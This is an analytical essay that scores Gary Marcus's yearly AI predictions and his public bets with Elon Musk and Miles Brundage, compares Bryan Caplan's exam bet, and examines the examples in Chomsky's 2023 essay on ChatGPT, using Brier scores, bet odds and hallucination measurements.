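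| OpenAI previews products long before they are solid and widely available | Business | Continuity | Partly right |
| Few if any radiologists lose their jobs to AI | Jobs | Continuity | Right |
| Driverless cars run in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West | Deployment | Continuity | Partly right |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Law | Continuity | Right |
| Power consumption rises; few companies are open about theirs | Energy | Change, along an existing trend | Right |
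| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Jobs | Continuity | Right |
| He stands by three earlier forecasts about o3 | Ability | – | Not scored |

The last item refers to three forecasts that Marcus made the previous year, an hour before OpenAI announced o3. The table leaves it out because counting three earlier forecasts as one would distort the total. Of the other 16 items, 13 were right and 3 partly right.

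Marcus was right about regulation in the United States. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its own AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the world would turn to Europe for guidance. OpenAI did preview one model long before release, the one that reached a gold-medal score on the Mathematical Olympiad problems in July, but it gave free users GPT-5 on the day of its announcement. Driverless taxis did run in a modest number of cities, but several of those were in China.

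The verdict on agents was the closest call. Hashim's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* says that many people spent Christmas 2025 discovering what Claude Code could do with Anthropic's newest model, and calls it the first impressive autonomous agent he had used. Programming is not a "very narrow" use, which counts against Marcus's prediction. But METR found that the same model fails about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The prediction was about reliability, which an agent can lack while still being impressive and useful.

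So Marcus did not inflate his grade by much. A larger but less trustworthy count produced a similar result. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* describes a dataset of 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts, which Claude and ChatGPT scored against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. His claims about specific technical faults scored best. No person checked the verdicts, and the two models disagreed on borderline cases. In a discussion copied on frontpage, the dataset's creator conceded that having a language model judge claims about language models is circular, and said he had no clean answer to that.

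### What 16 out of 17 is worth

Suppose "high confidence" means 90%. Sixteen correct forecasts each have a Brier score of 0.01, and the miss has 0.81, so the average is

(16 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 17 ≈ 0.057

That is much better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time, but 14 of the 17 items predict only that things will stay the same. The persistence forecast would have made the same predictions on those items without any knowledge of AI. The skill score therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. The table below accepts Marcus's count of 16 correct predictions and assumes that the baseline gets the same item wrong as he did.

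| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Marcus's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0.250 | 0.77 |
| Nothing changes, with 100% confidence; also wrong about power consumption | 0.118 | 0.52 |
| Present conditions and trends continue, with 100% confidence | 0.059 | 0.03 |
| Present conditions and trends continue, with 90% confidence | 0.057 | 0 |

The respectable amount of skill in the second row comes entirely from the item on power consumption. A literal persistence forecast assumes that consumption will stay level, but data centres had been using more electricity for years and hardly anyone expected that growth to stop. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and the skill in them is close to zero.

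Marcus can object that predicting no change was controversial at the time. He addressed the 2025 list to Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Compared with Musk's guess, Marcus's forecast that AGI would not arrive shows plenty of skill.

The objection is strongest for one prediction from 2024. Marcus complained that Habryka gave him no credit for saying that GPT-5 would not come that year, when practically everybody thought it was imminent. Someone looked up the prediction markets and found that in January 2024 one of them gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before January 2025. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.58, while a 90% forecast that it would not appear has a score of 0.01, for a skill score of 0.98 against the market. The persistence forecast would have done just as well. But it is risky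 to predict no change when an informed crowd expects one, and Marcus deserves credit for doing so.

Most of Marcus's 2025 predictions had few opponents. *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, turned many of them into questions. In late 2025 the site's users put the chance of AGI arriving that year at 4%, and the chance that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce at 99.9%. The answers were fairly clear by then, so comparing these odds with a forecast made in January would be unfair to Marcus. Even so, it is hard to find anybody who thought that AI would take a tenth of the world's jobs within twelve months. Inverting the predictions shows the same problem, since the opposite of "copyright lawsuits will continue" is that every lawsuit ends by December.

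Other forecasters have made predictions that could prove either too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 2018, the roboticist Brooks (2026) published predictions with specific years and promised to report on them every January for 32 years, so he can be wrong if an event comes too early or too late. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) picks an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, including mathematics and video, and gives AI roughly an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If AI manages all the easier tasks and most of the harder ones, those odds will clearly have been too low. Marcus's list includes no item on which a more optimistic forecaster would have been narrowly right.

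### Have hallucinations persisted?

Marcus's prediction that hallucinations would continue to "haunt" generative AI is the most substantive of the 17, because hallucinations limit what people can safely use these systems for and companies were working hard to remove them. The prediction could mean that developers would not eliminate hallucinations, or that they would not reduce them much. Measurements from 2025 support the first reading but not the second.

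OpenAI published the figures below about its own models. Each is the share of questions or answers in which the model made a false claim. The three tests are too different to compare their results.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about public figures, no web search | o1: 16% | o3 (April 2025): 33% |
| Short, hard factual questions, no web search | o4-mini: 75% | Small GPT-5 with reasoning: 26% |
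| Samples of real users' prompts, with web search | o3: 22% | GPT-5 with reasoning: 4.8% |

The problem got worse on at least one test in the spring of 2025, when o3 made false claims about public figures twice as often as its predecessor. With GPT-5's reasoning on, the share of answers to real users' prompts that had a major factual error then fell by more than three quarters. Without reasoning, GPT-5's rate was 11.6%, still well below the older GPT-4o's 20.6%.

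The second row shows how OpenAI got part of the improvement. The small GPT-5 model answered 22% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than o4-mini's 24%. It made far fewer false claims because it declined to answer 52% of the questions, while o4-mini declined only 1%. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong. Declining more often is a real gain for users, but it does not mean the newer model had learned more facts.

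All of these figures come from the company selling the models, so outside tests are a useful check. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of them and a major accuracy problem in 20%. The study does not contradict OpenAI's later numbers, because they had gathered the answers before GPT-5 came out and news is a hard case that changes daily.

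Most of the evidence for 2026 is about whether chatbots still make these errors. In February Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was checking, and it found multiple errors. Grok, for instance, mistook an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack in London. Full Fact was testing claims that had already confused people, so its examples are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. In March IFP (2026), a research news service at New York University, reported a study in which ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time. It did considerably worse after the researchers allowed for lucky guesses, and it sometimes changed its answer when they repeated a question. The study measured reasoning and consistency, and wrong answers of that kind are not always hallucinations.

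Marcus's 2025 item requires only that hallucinations not be eliminated, so it was correct, and the claim still holds in 2026. The stronger claim that they would not be reduced was wrong for 2025, at least for OpenAI's models in ordinary use with web search. Neither 2026 test gives a rate that could show whether the fall has continued. His August 2025 list went further, saying that GPT-5's hallucinations would be "common, and easily induced". At about one answer in twenty, "common" is arguable. A prediction in January 2025 that the rate would fall by less than half that year would have been riskier and probably wrong.

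### The predictions that went wrong

In his review of 2024, Marcus admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, let alone one that valued it at more than $150 billion. He gave himself partial credit for predicting that people would remember 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, a prediction he now thought overstated. AI-generated misinformation had spread as he warned, but it had done less damage than he feared. He also acknowledged that his 2023 suggestion that OpenAI might someday look like WeWork, the office-rental company whose value collapsed, had not come true.

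After admitting his mistake about investors, Marcus repeated it. He predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they rose steeply. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in March 2026 and reported that the company was now seeking $1.4 trillion. "Could well be" is a hedge, and if it is read as 50%, his penalty is only 0.25. But anyone who had bet against these companies because of the forecast would have lost a lot of money. He also predicted with medium confidence that some European systems would catch up with those of the US and China, but none reached the front rank in 2025.

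These misses all predicted a change, usually a fall in the industry's fortunes. Marcus has done much worse on such predictions than on his predictions that a technical fault would persist, though a few have held up better. He warned in December 2022 that people would start to die in connection with chatbots, and he counts a death in 2023 as confirmation. His low-confidence items for 2025 included a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. Metaculus users gave that a 19% chance late in the year. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, so whether this was "large-scale" is a matter of judgment, and calling the prediction partly right seems fair. It was a better forecast than most of his high-confidence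 ones.

### The 2026 list so far

In Marcus's list for 2026, most of the predictions run to the end of December, so the verdicts here are provisional.

He again predicted no AGI, this time in 2026 or 2027. The prediction is not yet due, but it looks likely to hold for 2026. He also doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, and that now looks wrong. In September 2026, Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that Marcus was disputing that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, was AGI.

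Marcus expected domestic robots to be "all demo and very little product", a prediction that is not yet due. A scorer would need to decide now what "very little" allows, perhaps fewer than 10,000 humanoid robots doing unsupervised housework by the end of the year. Otherwise, a company could sell a few hundred and both sides would claim to be right. He also wrote that work on alternatives such as world models and neurosymbolic AI would "escalate". It has, with LeCun's new company as one example, but any increase would have fulfilled that prediction.

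His forecast about politics has done well. He said that the backlash against AI would grow and that AI would be an election issue in the midterms for the first time. Opposition to data centres became a major campaign issue. The collection of forecasts that Hashim edited also predicted that progressives would campaign on public dislike of AI. Marcus also said that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from the technology, a forecast with no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. There was no sign of this by the end of September, when *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported the opposite.

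Marcus wrote that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence. Hashim predicted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI would continue to soar. Hashim's prediction had clearly held up better through September 2026. Marcus had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so he could still say the turn began in 2025 if they crash later. But 2025 was not the peak in the valuations investors actually paid, because OpenAI was valued higher in March 2026 than at any time in 2025.

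In the last item on his list, Marcus predicted that he would be less accurate in 2026 than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas and so harder to forecast. This is a sensible expectation, and each of his other predictions that fails will make this one more likely to be correct.

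## Bets on what AI would not master by 2027 and 2029

Gary Marcus graded his own yearly lists of predictions and paid nothing when he was wrong. In a bet, a forecaster has to agree on the wording with an opponent, accept a deadline, let judges decide the result and pay after losing. This leaves less work for whoever scores the prediction. But the two sides can still mean different things by "read a novel", and people usually infer more about each side's beliefs from the stakes than they should.

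### The challenge to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered the next day to bet $100,000 against it. He took AGI to mean flexible, general intelligence as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. To make that testable, he adapted five predictions from work with Ernest Davis. In 2029, he wrote, AI would still be unable to:

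1. watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a non-expert;
5. convert arbitrary published proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

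Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes would not establish the "general" part of AGI.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other experts had added money and the pool had reached $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's website. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, but his silence is weak evidence of doubt, because half a million dollars means little to him and accepting would have given a critic a lot of publicity. The offer is stronger evidence of what Marcus believed, since with equal stakes he could expect to come out ahead only if he thought AI had less than an even chance of managing three of the five.

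Nobody accepted the bet, so its details were never settled. For example, "in 2029" could mean the first day of that year or the last. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three tasks, since three separate systems would not be general. He openly marked this as an addition, and it fits his original point about generality, but the 2022 wording did not require it. This requirement matters less now than it would have in 2022, because the leading models handle text, images and code together.

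### Where the five tasks stand

**Films.** The 2022 wording does not exclude films that the model has read about. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model picking out plot points in *Sherlock Jr.*, a 44-minute silent comedy from 1924 by Buster Keaton. People have been publishing descriptions of the film for a century. A fair test would use films on the day of their release and ask about things the dialogue does not reveal, since a model can follow much of a plot from the soundtrack alone. No such test has settled the film task yet.

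**Novels.** The best early test came from Marzena Karpinska and colleagues in 2024. They wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about recently published novels, one true and one false, and a model had to judge both correctly. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, got 55.8% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing. That was poor for a task that readers find easy, but GPT-4o is several generations old. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of other people's forecasts, judged that by the end of 2025 AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. Of the five tasks, this is probably the one AI is closest to mastering, although nobody has said what score would count as "reliably".

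**Cooking.** Marcus based this task on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposal that a robot should be able to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's house. No robot cooks nearly as well as a competent person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no humanoid robot in use is even 1% as productive as a person. Brooks has long been sceptical of humanoid robots, but even their makers do not claim that they can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus told The Next Web in *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) that he did not expect general-purpose humanoids this decade, and that forecast looks likely to hold.

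**Code.** AI agents write programs of well over 10,000 lines, but the hard requirements are "reliably" and "bug-free". If bugs occur independently and at a steady rate, a system can average no more than one bug in about 14,400 lines to produce 10,000 clean lines half the time, and no more than one in about 195,000 to do so 95% of the time. The programming handbook *Code Complete* puts the industry average at 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code, so a human team's program of this length would usually contain at least ten. Read literally, the task requires more than professional programmers achieve. Testing also can't prove that a program has no bugs, so a judge can establish failure more easily than success.

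**Proofs.** The strongest evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers.

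Strictly speaking, this still does not pass Marcus's test. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge released only the Lean code, without a paper, so there was no written proof to convert. Marcus's test requires a system to translate proofs written by people, who skip steps, write "it is easy to see" and rely on results that no formal library contains. The system has to fill those gaps. One that can help to write 17 million lines of valid proof can probably translate many shorter papers, but the test requires it to handle arbitrary proofs.

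Marcus ordered the five tasks from easiest to hardest for most people. The order for machines has been different so far, with AI much further along on formal proof, which he put last, than on cooking. This difference was behind a new argument in 2026. On August 31 Musk predicted on X that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, except work that involves "shaping atoms". His prediction excludes cooking but covers Marcus's other four tasks, two years before the 2029 deadline. Marcus doubted it, noting that Musk had pushed back an earlier date, and said he had twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and received no answer.

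After the Riemann proof, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quoted LeCun's reply that robots still cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. LeCun's point supports Marcus on cooking, but Marcus would still lose his challenge if AI passed three of the other four tasks. The challenge is **not yet due**.

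### The bet with Miles Brundage

Musk never took the bet, but Miles Brundage accepted one with a later deadline. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected very rapid progress. On December 30, 2024, he and Marcus published a list of ten tasks and set a deadline of the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

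Four of the tasks come from the challenge to Musk. The two men dropped cooking so that the result would not depend on robot hardware. They also tightened the earlier wording, so that the film must be one the system has not seen and the system may not read reviews of it. They added a panel of judges. Both men must approve the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide.

The judges decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, even if nobody has actually done it. Marcus and Brundage put those resources at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. This is fair to Brundage, since a company may see no profit in writing obituaries, but the panel may have to judge a system that nobody built. Ten separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed.

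The tasks differ a great deal in how objectively a panel can judge them.

| What the judges can rely on | Tasks | What they still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks the result | Convert published proofs into verifiable form | Whether the formal theorem matches the written one |
| Scores and software tests | Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | How many games make "almost any"; whether undetected bugs remain |
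| Questions with agreed answers | Follow an unseen film; understand a new novel | Which interpretations count; whether the system knows "when to laugh" |
| Facts that people can look up | Write short biographies and obituaries; write legal briefs | Whether the writing is engaging, cogent and persuasive |
| Expert opinion | Write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Almost everything, including how much a person helped |

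Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so AI must do at least one of the three in the last row even if it does the other seven perfectly. Marcus could therefore win even if AI can follow films, write clean code, draft sound legal briefs and formalise proofs. That would still be a reasonable outcome for a bet about AGI, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that AI cannot do ordinary work.

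After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the proof task to papers whose background is already in formal libraries, or close to what those libraries contain, and required 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. This limit makes the task easier, but requiring a perfect score makes it harder. A system that succeeds on 90% of such papers would pass only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). For an even chance of passing, it would need a success rate of nearly 97%.

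### What the odds reveal

A person who bets only when the bet looks favourable reveals a limit on what they believe. If the stakes are S for one's own side and T for the opponent's, the bet breaks even at

probability of winning = S ÷ (S + T)

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet favors him only if the probability that AI will do eight of the tasks is above 20/22, or about 91%. It favors Marcus at any lower probability, so he might think Brundage has a 1% chance of winning or an 85% chance. Marcus and Brundage added a note to the published terms correctly warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

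The same asymmetry affects the Brier score. If AI falls short, Brundage will have a very bad score of at least 0.83, while Marcus's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.83. The bet is therefore not enough to judge how good a forecaster Marcus is. He would also have to give a probability before the deadline.

It is hard to be 91% sure that AI will master at least eight of ten tasks. Suppose Brundage gave AI a 95% chance on each of the seven tasks that are easier to check and a 50% chance on each of the three that need expert opinion. If the results were independent, his chance of winning would be about 74%. To pass 91%, he would have to raise the chance on each of the three to about 75%. The results are surely linked, since a much better model would improve at most of the tasks, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, anyone who took his side for the money would have had to be confident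 about Nobel-caliber science within three years.

Brundage may not have taken the bet for the money. Both men promised to donate whoever wins, and the winner chooses the charity that receives his own donation. If Brundage loses, his $20,000 goes to Marcus's preferred cause instead of his own. Because this penalty is mild, he could have accepted for publicity, or to encourage concrete forecasts, even if he thought his chance of winning was somewhat below 91%. Marcus and Brundage wrote that the point of the bet was public discussion and not financial gain, although they also said the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence.

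Outside forecasters expected Marcus to win his bet with Brundage. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance, which meant Brundage could expect to lose about $16,000. The site's users also expected Marcus to lose his challenge to Musk, giving a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of his five earlier tasks before 2030. These forecasts are compatible, because the bet with Brundage sets a much higher bar. It requires AI to do eight tasks out of ten, some of them at prize-winning level, two years sooner. Both forecasts are nearly two years old, so they show only what informed people expected when the bet began.

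The odds of a bet are harder to interpret when one side pays first. Bryan Caplan has made such bets with people who fear that AI will end the world. Under the bet described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn must return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. For Colburn, this is a loan at more than 19% a year above inflation. If he could have borrowed the same money at 5% above inflation, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he puts the chance that the world ends by 2030 at roughly 40% or more. If his alternative was an expensive credit card, we can infer almost nothing about his beliefs from the bet. Caplan made a similar bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, but with twelve years to repay, so the rate was only about 6% a year above inflation.

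### Why Marcus counts approximately zero

In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Taylor, looking at the end of 2025, had been only slightly more generous, judging that AI had perhaps solved the reading task but not any four of the ten. Both assessments favour Marcus. A count of zero is still defensible, although the leading systems improved a good deal in the meantime.

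The outcome of Marcus and Brundage's bet depends mostly on a few qualifiers. The system must answer questions about novels "reliably", formalise "arbitrary" proofs, learn "almost any" game, and write obituaries "without obvious hallucinations". A few failures can show that a system doesn't meet these conditions, but a single success cannot show that it does, although it would be enough to refute a prediction of "never". Apart from the proofs, none of the tasks has an agreed success rate.

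A system that makes a serious factual error in 5% of its obituaries would be very useful to an editor who checks its work. But a panel that asked for 20 obituaries without such an error would reject it nearly two times out of three, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36. Newspapers print corrections too, so a judge has to decide whether to require perfection or the error rate of a good newspaper. Marcus replies that people do not usually make things up. That is true of competent obituary writers, and it is a fair reason to count an invented fact as worse than a misspelt name.

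For the legal-brief task, the wording matters less than what counts as the system. Software can look up every case a brief cites and reject any that doesn't exist, so a system with that check can meet the condition about invented cases. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the argument, and only lawyers can say whether the brief is persuasive. Someone who counts the lookup as part of the system will probably mark this task as solved before someone who considers only a chatbot working alone.

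"Pulitzer-caliber" is the vaguest condition, because it sets the standard at the level of a prize without requiring the book to win one. A panel could make it testable by giving prize jurors a set of unpublished books, some by AI, without naming the authors, and asking which ones belong with that year's finalists. "Little or no human involvement" also needs a rule, because a person who reads a thousand machine-written novels and submits the best one has done some of the writer's work.

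The Riemann proof, which came eleven weeks after Marcus's count, is the first result that might count as a Nobel-caliber discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but few would dispute that the proof is at that level, and it confirms many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. Whether it qualifies depends on how much Alpöge contributed. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he steered the research toward a promising approach and credited Claude with the rapid progress near the end. A specialist choosing the direction is more than "little" involvement, so on the published account the task is probably not met. That account is his own, though, and the judges would want to know how much of the direction Claude could have found by itself.

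Careful forecasters also word their predictions ambiguously. *hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer, as AI systems proved one theorem after another, the author decided that the prediction had failed, then reread it and found the case more ambiguous than it had seemed.

Marcus's count of approximately zero is fair if the terms are read strictly, because nobody has published a demonstration of AI doing any of the ten tasks in full. On a charitable reading, where "reliably" means about as well as a competent person, AI has probably done the reading task and may be close on films, proofs and legal briefs. The bet is not due for another 13 months, and Marcus is the favourite, mainly because Brundage needs a prize-level success as well as nearly everything else in that time.

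### Caplan's exams

In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course and graded its answers as he would a student's. It got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and Caplan gave it the same midterm. It got an A. Because he had discussed the exam on his blog, some readers suspected that GPT-4 had seen it during training. So Caplan tried a new midterm, and GPT-4 got an A on that too.

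Caplan graded both exams himself, although each A brought him closer to losing the bet. The A's are more convincing because he had a reason to grade harshly. He did not redefine the exam or argue that an A no longer showed what he had thought it showed. He wrote that GPT-4 was the wolf, after decades of enthusiasts crying wolf about AI.

Caplan's bet was easier to judge than Marcus's because he had been writing and grading such exams for years before the bet, so neither side could change what an A meant. But it tested a narrower question. An A shows that a model can answer an economics exam as well as a good student, but not whether it understands economics, and it gives little evidence about how the model would do on work that takes longer than an exam.

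GPT-4 earned two A's within the first few months of Caplan's six-year bet. The bet requires A's on five of six exams, but the best later models are far better than GPT-4, so his forecast was almost certainly **wrong**.

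## Chomsky's 2023 essay on ChatGPT

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* on March 8, 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, and that intelligence consists of explaining. The essay was the best-known attack on chatbots that spring. It is mostly a theory supported by examples and, unlike Caplan's bet from the same spring, has no deadline or grading scale.

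Two of the essay's examples, why an apple falls and what the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" means, are easy to try on a chatbot. Testing the claim that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as humanly possible ones takes an experiment. Whether most of the other claims are true, such as the statement that a causal explanation "is thinking", depends on what the words mean.

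### What a failed example costs a theory

A theory can survive the failure of an example, depending on how firmly it predicted the result. Let h be the probability that a chatbot makes the predicted mistake if the theory is true, and k the probability that it makes the mistake anyway if the theory is false. If the chatbot answers correctly, the odds in favour of the theory are multiplied by

(1 − h) ÷ (1 − k)

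Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that the programs "may well" misread the sentence about John. If that means a 60% chance, and a chatbot would have a 10% chance of misreading it even if the theory were false, then a correct answer multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance beforehand should now give it about 31%. If the authors had been 95% sure of the mistake, the same correct answer would have reduced 50% to about 5%. The example and the theory therefore need to be judged separately.

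### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

"John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" means that John won't talk to Bill, but "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people can't talk to John. Chomsky and his co-authors thought a program might interpret the second sentence by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where John still eats something when the object is removed, and conclude that John won't talk to someone or other.

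The essay does not report testing ChatGPT on "John is too stubborn to talk to", its example of a sentence that language models may misread. *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, includes a test that one reader ran on the morning the essay appeared. Asked what the sentence meant, ChatGPT replied that John was unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that it was "difficult or impossible to communicate with John". This is the reading that the essay gives as correct. Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, also tried the sentence and reported that ChatGPT seemed to read it correctly, but he did not print the answers. Aaronson, a computer scientist, was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI. Both tests used the ChatGPT of the time, so the example failed before any later improvement in the model.

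One correct answer shows that the program can avoid the mistake, but not that it has learned the rule. The answer may have been in its training data, because Chomsky had analysed the same sentence in his 1986 book *Knowledge of Language*. A better test would mix new sentences such as "The guard is too tired to talk", "The guard is too tired to talk to" and "The guard is too tired to talk to Bill", and ask for each who is not talking. A program that had memorised the famous answer would get the second right and the other two wrong.

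The essay's reasoning about this example is also weak. It predicted the misreading because the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Most English speakers can't explain those rules either, but they understand the sentence. The essay itself says that a child builds a grammar unconsciously, while linguists work laboriously to produce an explicit version.

The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether models can explain grammar. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested a small version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It passed some simple tests, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", but failed to generalise basic rules for how words combine into phrases. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, object that some of the questions were unreasonable.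 One told the model that "glart" could mean either a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about which noun would be the subject. Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an extreme example and say they don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts.

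The prediction about John was **wrong**. Its hedge keeps the penalty small, with a Brier score of 0.36 if "may well" means 60%.

### The falling apple

Chomsky and his coauthors call "The apple falls" a description and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" a prediction. An explanation, they argue, adds a cause and a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity." They write that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

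ChatGPT could already produce sentences of this kind. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) found it good at generating causal explanations but poor at causal reasoning. It often identified causal links that did not exist, and its answers changed with the words the prompt used to express cause and effect. So a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the program can work out causes for itself.

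GPT-4 had a milder version of the same problem. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave it and three other models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as arithmetic in a base other than ten. The models did much worse on the altered tasks, though in most cases still better than chance. They usually passed a separate check of whether they understood the changed assumption. The results suggest that the models have some general ability but also rely a good deal on familiar cases.

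The apple example can be varied in the same way. An apple released underwater floats up. One released in an orbiting space station stays beside the hand because the station and the apple are falling together, even though gravity there is about 90% as strong as on the ground. Many people get these cases wrong, as does a model that always answers "because of gravity".

According to the essay, the programs' deepest flaw is that they cannot say "what could and could not be the case." A mathematical proof shows what is possible and what is not, and by 2025 models could write proofs good enough for a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. That is harder than the essay's example of explaining why an apple falls. Someone can still deny that the models understood their proofs, but that is a different objection from the essay's.

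If the apple example means that such programs cannot produce a causal explanation, it was wrong when the essay was published. It may instead mean that what they produce is not a real explanation, which no answer about apples can settle.

### What makes a language impossible

Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it normally, even though someone could write down its rules. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, gives the standard illustration. English turns "The dog will bark" into the question "Will the dog bark?" by moving "will", the third word, to the front. A rule that always moved the third word would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" The real rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, however many words come before it. Every known language has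 rules like this, which depend on how words group into phrases, but Hunter writes that rules based on counting words are unheard of.

Chomsky's explanation is that people are born with a "universal grammar" that excludes counting rules. He and his co-authors wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs have no such limits and "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In Quanta Magazine's summary (2025), the complaint is that the models learn too well to be relevant to linguistics.

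The essay linked this sentence to a single experiment that Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published in 2020. They had trained recurrent neural networks, an older type than the transformers behind ChatGPT, on text with reversed sentences or scrambled vocabularies. The networks still learned to match verbs with singular and plural subjects. The result was a reason to suspect that ChatGPT would behave the same way, but nobody had shown that it did.

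The evidence about which languages people can learn is weaker than the essay implies. According to *Language Re-generation* (2026), an often-cited study of people learning artificial languages focused on one individual, and most of the theoretical claims haven't been systematically tested. Researchers can't ethically raise a child to speak a language with counting-based rules, so "impossible" partly means that linguists have never found such a language.

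### Testing the claim with GPT-2

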